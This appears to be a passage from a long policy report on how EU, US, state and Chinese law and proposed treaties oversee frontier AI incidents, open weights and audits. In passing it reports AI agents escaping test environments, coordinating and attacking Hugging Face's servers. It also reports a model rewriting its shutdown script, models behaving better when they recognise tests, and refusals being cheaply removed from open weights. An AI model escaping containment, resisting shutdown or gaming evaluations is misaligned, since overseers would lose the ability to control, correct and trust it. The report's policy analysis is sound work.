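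A company in this position can still fill in every form. It can list the risks its staff have thought of, describe safeguards it hopes will work, and name a person to approve the agent's decisions, who may soon approve them without checking. X did something similar under a different European law when it filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. The AI Act is vulnerable to the same problem. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

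Reed and colleagues do not conclude that regulation is useless. They accept that the law can still hold companies responsible for what their agents do, but think it will become unworkable to do so on the basis of human foresight and control. They would have regulators pay more attention to developers and others in the supply chain who help to create the risk. (Microsoft helped to fund the research, although the proposal would probably mean more work for companies like Microsoft.)

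I would add that foresight demands less than the criticism supposes.

A regulator can ask whether a developer has safeguards to contain its agents, and who checks them, without understanding how the agents work. Before 2026, a developer might have said that nobody could foresee an agent breaking out of a test to attack a third party's servers. After the summer's incidents, no developer can say that, even though nobody can predict which agent will try it next or how.

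The open letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about the computation they use and the results of their evaluations. Records from data centres can confirm the computation, but evaluation results are harder to verify because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks, where a company may sincerely report a safeguard that doesn't work. It applies much less to notification and incident reporting, which require a company to state facts.

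Checking on companies requires staff, and Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. It has more than 30 companies to question, so there is about one safety specialist for each. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said of OpenAI's filing on the wiki that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", but whether that proves true depends a good deal on whether staff have time to read them closely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident.

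### How far the European market gives leverage

If OpenAI had told the AI Office about the 27 June alert on the day it happened, and the enforcement powers had already been in force, the AI Office could have demanded an explanation and a list of the monitors that were running. It would not have needed to control a model to do this.

The AI Office could also have threatened OpenAI's business. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. Losing access to European customers could cost it far more, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that is on the market. The threat works best on a developer that wants to sell the model. For example, the Commission could make release conditional on better containment of the next test, and a company that refused would have to give up the sales.

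Deterrence is weaker for incidents that nobody outside the company can see. If a regulator learns of one incident in five, an expected fine of €600 million falls to €120 million, and a company can lower the chance of detection further by not looking closely for incidents. The scientific experts who advise the Commission have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of a similar problem in reporting laws generally. If the duty to report begins only once a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. They recommend regular reports on models that companies use internally, even when nothing has gone wrong.

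Tying obligations to release may even push risk towards the stage that the Act covers least. A developer that finds the European rules burdensome can keep its best model in-house for longer and use it for its own research, where, on the narrow reading, it has almost no obligations to the Commission. There is no evidence that any company has done this because of the Act. But companies already have commercial reasons to use their strongest models internally first, and the Act does not discourage this.

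Lawmakers could close much of this gap by making the duties begin with training or internal use, and MLex reports that some are debating a change. An amended Act could require companies to report incidents from tests anywhere in the world as a condition of selling in Europe. But it could not give EU officials the power to enter a data centre in Texas and stop a test, and a developer with no European customers could ignore it.

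In an emergency, the AI Office can warn somebody closer to the test. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. If the test is running in the United States, how much the warning helps depends on the powers of the American authority that receives it.

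## The White House Accord, American bills and state laws

The American government can already take a frontier model out of use at short notice. In June 2026 it put two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to a letter from Sen. Warner's office (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation.

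Export controls are a blunt way to make AI safer. Officials can use them to restrict who has access to a model, but the controls set no standard for how a company contains its agents during a test. The Trump administration has preferred to rely on promises rather than rules for containment.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording to the incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

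Each company promised four layers of oversight, according to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
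| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment; keep them from hacking | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
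| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

A company can form a team, hire an auditor and convene a committee regardless of how its models behave. But the first layer depends on control, because the companies promised that their models would not break into computer systems or use them in ways nobody had planned. No developer has shown that it can ensure this for a capable agent with internet access. Only a plan is due in December, and each company will then write its own minimum standards.

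The accord clearly covers training, which gives it one advantage over the EU's rules. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, the stage that the AI Act covers least.

The accord names no penalty and no public body to enforce it. Auditors' findings go to the board committee and nobody has to publish them, although the signatories claim that the four layers will give the public confidence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord is not regulation in the narrow sense of binding commands. A company could openly skip the audit without breaking any law, though it might be liable under existing law for deceiving its customers or investors if it falsely claimed to have passed.

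The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but the vice president used the occasion to defend working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

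Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection is strong because, under the accord, the auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that it did not run on its hacking tests. If OpenAI had never intended the monitors to cover those tests, an auditor could have found every control operating as intended.

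The dates make this worse, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards. An auditor might use that month to help write the standards it would later audit the company against.

Supporters can reply that a weak promise now is better than a strong law that never passes. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations over a binding bill had stalled.

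### Bills that Congress has not passed

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. It would require developers to give access to a new model 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican had blocked the bill and that Warner would keep trying.

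Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had also failed two weeks earlier with a "kill switch" bill, formally the AI Emergency Button Act. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Express Tribune, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026). His objection alone shows very little about how a majority would vote.

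An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would have placed heavy demands on developers without giving anyone the power to stop a release. Developers would have had to give the National Security Agency the weights of a frontier model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the agency could only have offered guidance, and could not have vetoed the release or ordered the developer to fix what it found. The bill would also have left incident reporting voluntary, according to the summary from Sen. Warner's office. The later proposal for a Safety Board was considerably stricter on that point.

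Even this would go further than the current testing scheme. Under an executive order, companies may choose to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. In August the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with the companies but declined to publish it. Fortune quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

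All these deadlines count back from a release, so they would have missed the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incidents to be reported whether or not the model has been released. The text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists a model's "evading control" of its developer or user among the risks it covers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, even if no harm is shown. On that reading, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by about the end of May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis also criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events, so a report in May might not have led to any action.

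### The states go first

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law covers developers once they begin training such a model, so a company cannot avoid all of its duties by keeping the model in-house.

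Serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could matter as much as the deadlines. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An employee with legal protection could take such a warning to the state.

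But California defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued in good faith that the break-in was neither kind of incident.

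New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a frontier law too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the draft federal Great American AI Act and finds that the draft's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports largely match theirs. The draft would require the frameworks to cover a company's internal use of its models as well as their release.

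Four of these measures have fixed fines, which the accord lacks.

| Measure | When it applies | Fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Not passed |
| Bipartisan House draft with licensed auditors | Before release, and after an accident | $1 million per violation | Not passed |
| California, SB 53 | From the start of training | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
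| New York, RAISE Act | During development and after release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These sums are tiny for a company that spends billions on training, and far smaller than the fines under the EU's AI Act, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Such a company would probably care less about a $1 million fine than about a public finding that it had broken a safety law, especially if it planned to sell shares.

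The federal government may override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House (2026) then asked Congress, in its National Policy Framework, to replace burdensome state rules with national ones, but Congress had not enacted the framework by July. A president cannot repeal a state's statute by executive order, so developers have to obey the state laws until Congress or a court sets them aside.

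The content of the rules that replace the state laws matters more than which government writes them. The public would keep much of what the states now require if Congress adopted something like the Great American AI Act, but would lose the fines, the published frameworks and the duty to report incidents if Congress removed the state laws and left only the accord.

Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If granted, the order would have two advantages over most of the bills, because it would apply before release and defying it could put OpenAI in contempt of court. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, which experts disagree about. Courts also usually fit an order to the harm a plaintiff has proved, and a general ban on developing models is much broader than a remedy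 for any one injury.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Some scholars want private oversight on different terms from the accord's. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms as its regulator. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a firm that let its clients do harm would lose its licence.

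Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and in return the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball also holds that governing AI need not mean absolute control over it. This is a good answer to the view that Yampolskiy's argument proves oversight is pointless. An auditor who finds half of a company's unmonitored tests has made an accident less likely without controlling any model.

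The practical case for private regulators is that governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. The EU's AI Office had about one safety specialist for each company it questioned. A private firm can pay more and change its methods without waiting for a legislature.

The obvious danger is that a developer will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top marks to many that later collapsed. The accord has even less protection against this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. (Desai's own firm sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter standards.)

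Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government can withdraw a private regulator's licence if it is too lenient. That should work well for harms that happen often, such as fraud, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have a worse record than others. It works badly for rare disasters. If a lenient regulator's client has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and the regulator's record would look excellent throughout. To detect the leniency, officials would have to judge the regulator's methods as well as its results, which would take much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to let them do without.

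The House draft in the table comes close to this model. Federally licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reports industry complaints about the audits and the data companies would have to share. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the AI companies. Neither measure would remove the conflict of interest entirely, but both would give a public body some power over auditors or at least information about them.

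### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can verify much about a company without being able to predict how its models will behave. They can check logs to see which tests the monitors covered, when an alert went off and how long staff took to respond. They can also ask who has the authority to stop a training run, and call that person at 3 a.m. to see whether they answer. This information would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026.

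It is much harder to certify how the model itself will behave. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 3,000 tasks and it never tries to break out. By a standard statistical rule, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean tests, with 95% confidence. The auditor can therefore report that the agent tries to break out less than once in 1,000 tasks. But roughly 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's July tests. If each independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to break out, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would try.

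The auditor would need about 360,000 clean tests to bring that chance down to 1%. A company could automate those, so the assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger problem than the number of tests. The tests have to resemble real work, and the agents must not behave better because they recognise a test. The agents also have to act independently, but OpenAI's agents shared a message board and joined in one another's attacks. And the result applies only to the version the auditor tested, which the developer may replace within weeks.

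An honest audit report would therefore certify the company's procedures, give a failure rate for the tests performed, and state what it left out. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of questions for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord makes that mistake more likely because it doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a customer may learn that a company passed its audit without learning what the auditor examined.

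### Does a duty to have an off-switch create one?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the requirement, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted while the bill was still a draft. Kennedy's bill brought the idea back.

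A duty like this can give a company the ability to shut down its models if only carelessness stands in the way. The company may have no list of where its models are running, or nobody on duty with the authority to switch them off. A law can make it keep the list, appoint the person and hold drills, none of which requires a scientific advance. Anthropic's response to the export controls in June shows that, even without a kill switch law, a developer can withdraw a model from all its customers within hours when the copies run on servers it uses.

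But turning away customers is easier than stopping an agent that is trying to stay active. A switch also doesn't help until somebody notices a problem. At OpenAI, nobody would have used one from 8 to 19 July because nobody knew there was a reason to. A more capable agent might also copy itself to computers that the developer doesn't know about. If nobody knows how to prevent this, passing a statute that requires a working switch won't show developers how to do it.

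The law can also keep a system out of use until its developer has shown that the shutdown switch works. Many countries require regular brake tests, which keep cars that fail off the road but don't repair their brakes. For today's models, a shutdown test before large training runs and releases would probably burden developers little, since most could pass it. For a superintelligence of the kind Yampolskiy describes, no test could be convincing, because the system might cooperate with a drill and resist a real shutdown. Requiring convincing proof would therefore amount to a ban, while accepting weaker evidence would mean certifying a switch that might not work.

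SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only models under the developer's control. This was sensible, because a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. An American kill switch law would also not enable US officials to shut down a model whose developer is in Beijing and whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

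## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the reach of one country's law

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model of this kind. Its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, announced it in October 2026 and has let anyone download the weights since 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7% on a test of realistic programming tasks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain it as they like. Legislators in Washington or Brussels have little power over Moonshot and none over copies already on other people's computers.

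### What Moonshot removed before the release

During training, Kimi became steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in Kimi's general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, to measure the difference.

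The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. The version trained on the security data succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version in 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. So the new training raised the score by 57.5 points, and removing the data reversed about a sixth of that gain.

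Leaving knowledge out of a model is still a stronger safeguard than training the model to refuse, because refusals are cheap to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users of Kimi K3 may not have needed to remove its refusals at all. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop British and American government testers who asked it for help with attacks.

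Someone who wants the missing knowledge back has to supply it, but much of it is in public databases and textbooks. Moonshot also showed how far further training can go when it built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July. A well-funded group could start from those weights and leave the security data in. Removing the data therefore mainly hinders people with little money or skill, but it is still worth doing because there are many of them.

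Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have been public for at least three months, so its weights don't extend what AI can do in an attack. But as closed models improve, this standard permits the release of increasingly dangerous weights, with no level at which to stop. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a customer who attacks a bank, which Moonshot cannot do to someone who has downloaded Kimi.

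DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December that requires a second approval before anyone can download a model the company has approved for its own servers, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In a test by the research group Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The second approval makes sense because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

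### What Chinese law required

Chinese law does not seem to have required Moonshot to reduce Kimi's hacking ability. China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public as a service. Under measures from August 2023, the provider of a service that could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. Providers had filed 748 such services by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter chinapolicy. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) adds that the regulator can take down services that haven't filed, and that the founder of one, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. These rules apply to Moonshot's own chatbot in China, but not to a person in Ohio who runs Kimi's weights.

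Some Chinese scholars want rules on the weights themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would only have to register basic models, but would submit frontier models to a security assessment and generally keep the most sensitive ones unpublished. In August, scholars and state media were still only discussing the idea. On 3 November, the day before the Kimi weights came out, China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life, but also said it would keep encouraging open AI.

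Export law came closer to affecting the release. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. A separate rule that took effect the same day requires companies to register certain exports in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro counts as one of the 23 technologies.

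Even if it does, the draft would probably not have stopped Moonshot. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation that open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on application, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. This is backwards from a safety standpoint, because a government can't take back model weights once they are published.

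### Copies that nobody can recall

If Moonshot discovered a serious danger in K3.1 Pro, it could fix the version on its own servers and publish new weights, but nobody who had downloaded the old weights would have to switch. Developers also build on one another's models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. The House report points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

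Foreign law has some power over the developer. The EU's AI Act covers models that a company supplies for free in the EU, so it may well apply to Moonshot, and the Commission can order a recall. But a recall works only if someone can collect the product. A fine might still influence the next release if Moonshot has European revenue to protect.

Cheung and Wang find that the United States, by contrast, has no legal tool for regulating published weights. A federal rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

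### How far behind open models are

The harm that open weights can do depends partly on how soon they match the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights were released with the first date a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind closed models at release |
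|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and still led the open-weight models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so its lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

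In hacking, the gap may be smaller than a general score suggests. American government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier on cyber tasks, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But in one Anthropic test of 410 attempts to exploit software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Claude Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, the House report notes.

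A law that keeps a dangerous closed model off the market may therefore provide only two to six months before people can download a similar model. Software companies can use those months to find and repair flaws, and a government that knows about the delay can plan for it.

### Levers at home

A government can refuse to buy an AI model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a bar would work even if the government had no control over the models.

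The chairmen's comparison with Huawei shows what happens when a government only warns. A House committee called Huawei's network equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models are harder to find than radio equipment, so the chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, a contractor might break the ban unknowingly.

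Limits on government purchasing do little to reduce private use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs a customised Qwen model on servers in the United States, in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so there was no purchase for a trade sanction to block. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has also considered promoting American open models as an alternative. That might reduce dependence on China, but a criminal can misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

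Duties on hosting and cloud firms would reach more people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory would require 18 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many chips, so most who want to run such a model have to rent them. A law could require cloud firms to verify who rents large amounts of computing power and to cut off customers who use it for attacks.

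There is little evidence yet on how well this would work against open-weight models. A cloud firm that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer runs, and finding out would mean inspecting private work. The customers who are easiest to identify, such as Airbnb, are the least likely to attack anyone. A determined attacker can rent machines abroad or use a smaller model. A law could require a host such as Hugging Face to delete the files, which would slow casual users, but people who already have copies could share them elsewhere.

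Punishing misuse has the widest reach in principle, since hacking a bank is a crime whichever model the attacker uses. In late September and early October, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running at least partly on a DeepSeek model. If an attacker runs a model's weights privately, the police have no account records to request. Punishment also does not deter an AI agent that does harm by itself.

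### Chip controls after four years

Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. These limits apply before a model exists and don't require control over how the model behaves.

The controls seem to have kept computing power scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which he thought put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also cite his estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But the controls cannot explain the whole shortage. China's biggest technology firms together invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, while the four largest American ones invested $350 billion or more.

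Export controls have done much less to hold back Chinese models. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models and ahead of the best American open-weight model. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 despite being on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. A country with a twentieth of America's computing power can stay close if a few laboratories concentrate their share on training, since America uses much of its own to serve customers. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power those laboratories need.

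Copying is another possible explanation. The House report accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and train their own on it, a practice called distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. If the accusation is right, chip controls still leave developers a method that requires far fewer chips.

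The controls may also have encouraged the release of weights. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open models partly to make up for its lack of chips, since developers around the world then improve the models for free. Companies had commercial reasons too. A Zhipu director said that American customers wouldn't accept the company's hosted service, so it had to release open models to enter that market. The controls have probably slowed China's largest training runs, and without them the gap might have closed entirely. But they have delayed public access to dangerous abilities only by months.

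### The case for openness

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran GLM-5.2, an older Zhipu model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen passwords outside the company's systems.

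Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but added that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Commercial providers could also solve part of the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance, though that would not help a small company that is attacked on a weekend and hasn't already applied.

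Open weights also protect users from losing access. When American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June, its customers had no way to keep using them. If a hospital runs an open model on its own computers, nobody outside the hospital can switch it off. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model that works on their phone without a signal.

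The cassava model is tiny, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier in July. Much of the benefit of openness therefore doesn't depend on publishing the most capable weights immediately. Delaying the release of models with strong hacking ability by a year would not have affected the farmers, but it would have hindered Hugging Face, because investigators need a model good enough to follow what an advanced attacker did.

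### Would strict rules move development abroad?

Opponents of strict national rules argue that companies would relocate or lose their customers to foreign rivals, and the same harm would happen under weaker oversight. The country with the rules would lose both the industry and the ability to influence it.

Some of the evidence supports this, especially the evidence about customers. Hugging Face switched from American models to a Chinese one within days because the American ones refused the work. No law required those refusals, but a law that did would lead more people to switch. An American ban on open weights would also have left K3.1 Pro available while removing Amazon Ergo, its closest American competitor. The American companies Airbnb and DoorDash are weaker examples because they chose Chinese models mainly for price and ease of customisation, not because of a strict rule.

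Developers show less sign of moving. Most of the large American ones signed the EU's code of practice instead of giving up European customers. Developers have also stayed in California since its law took effect in January, but the fines are so small that this is weak evidence. A frontier developer also needs enormous numbers of chips, and Liang estimates that China has a twentieth of the American supply. OpenAI's new monitoring costs money, but probably far less than moving to a country where chips are scarce.

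Developers could face regulation in China too. In July officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Their reasons were national security and control of the technology, probably more than the safety of foreigners, but publishing fewer weights would still reduce misuse abroad. Xi Jinping, however, called for more openness the same month. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued.

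The effect of American rules on China also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is disputed. If they rely heavily on copying American models, strict American rules would slow both countries, because there would be less to copy. If they don't, a long American pause would let them take the lead. Their reliance is probably somewhere in between, so a pause of a few months would set the United States back only a little, but one of several years could set it back a great deal.

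So the relocation argument is weak against rules that require developers to contain their tests and report incidents, because complying is much less of a burden than leaving. It is much stronger against a national ban on open weights or a long halt to training, because one foreign developer that carries on can undo most of the benefit. Governments that want either policy would need China and the United States to accept the same limits, and each of the two would want proof that the other was complying.

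## Treaty proposals that allow development under inspection

No treaty allows the United States and China to inspect each other's AI laboratories. Several scholars have proposed agreements that would let companies keep building powerful models as long as inspectors found the risk acceptable. If both countries joined, a developer could not escape the rules by moving from one to the other. But inspection reduces the danger only to the extent that inspectors can recognise a dangerous model.

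### What exists in December 2026

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention mainly covers AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. Each country chooses how to deal with risks from other private AI. The convention excludes national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

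That exception might have covered OpenAI's tests in July, because agents that break into servers can violate people's privacy. But the convention doesn't provide for inspectors or set a compute threshold, and member countries report on their own progress. The United States signed it in 2024, but it binds only countries that ratify it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council.

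The United Nations has its scientific panel and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make binding rules. An opinion piece published on Singapore Law Watch concedes that the UN moves slowly but argues that the Dialogue is valuable because every country has a seat, including those that build no powerful models but will be affected by them.

### What leaders and companies asked for

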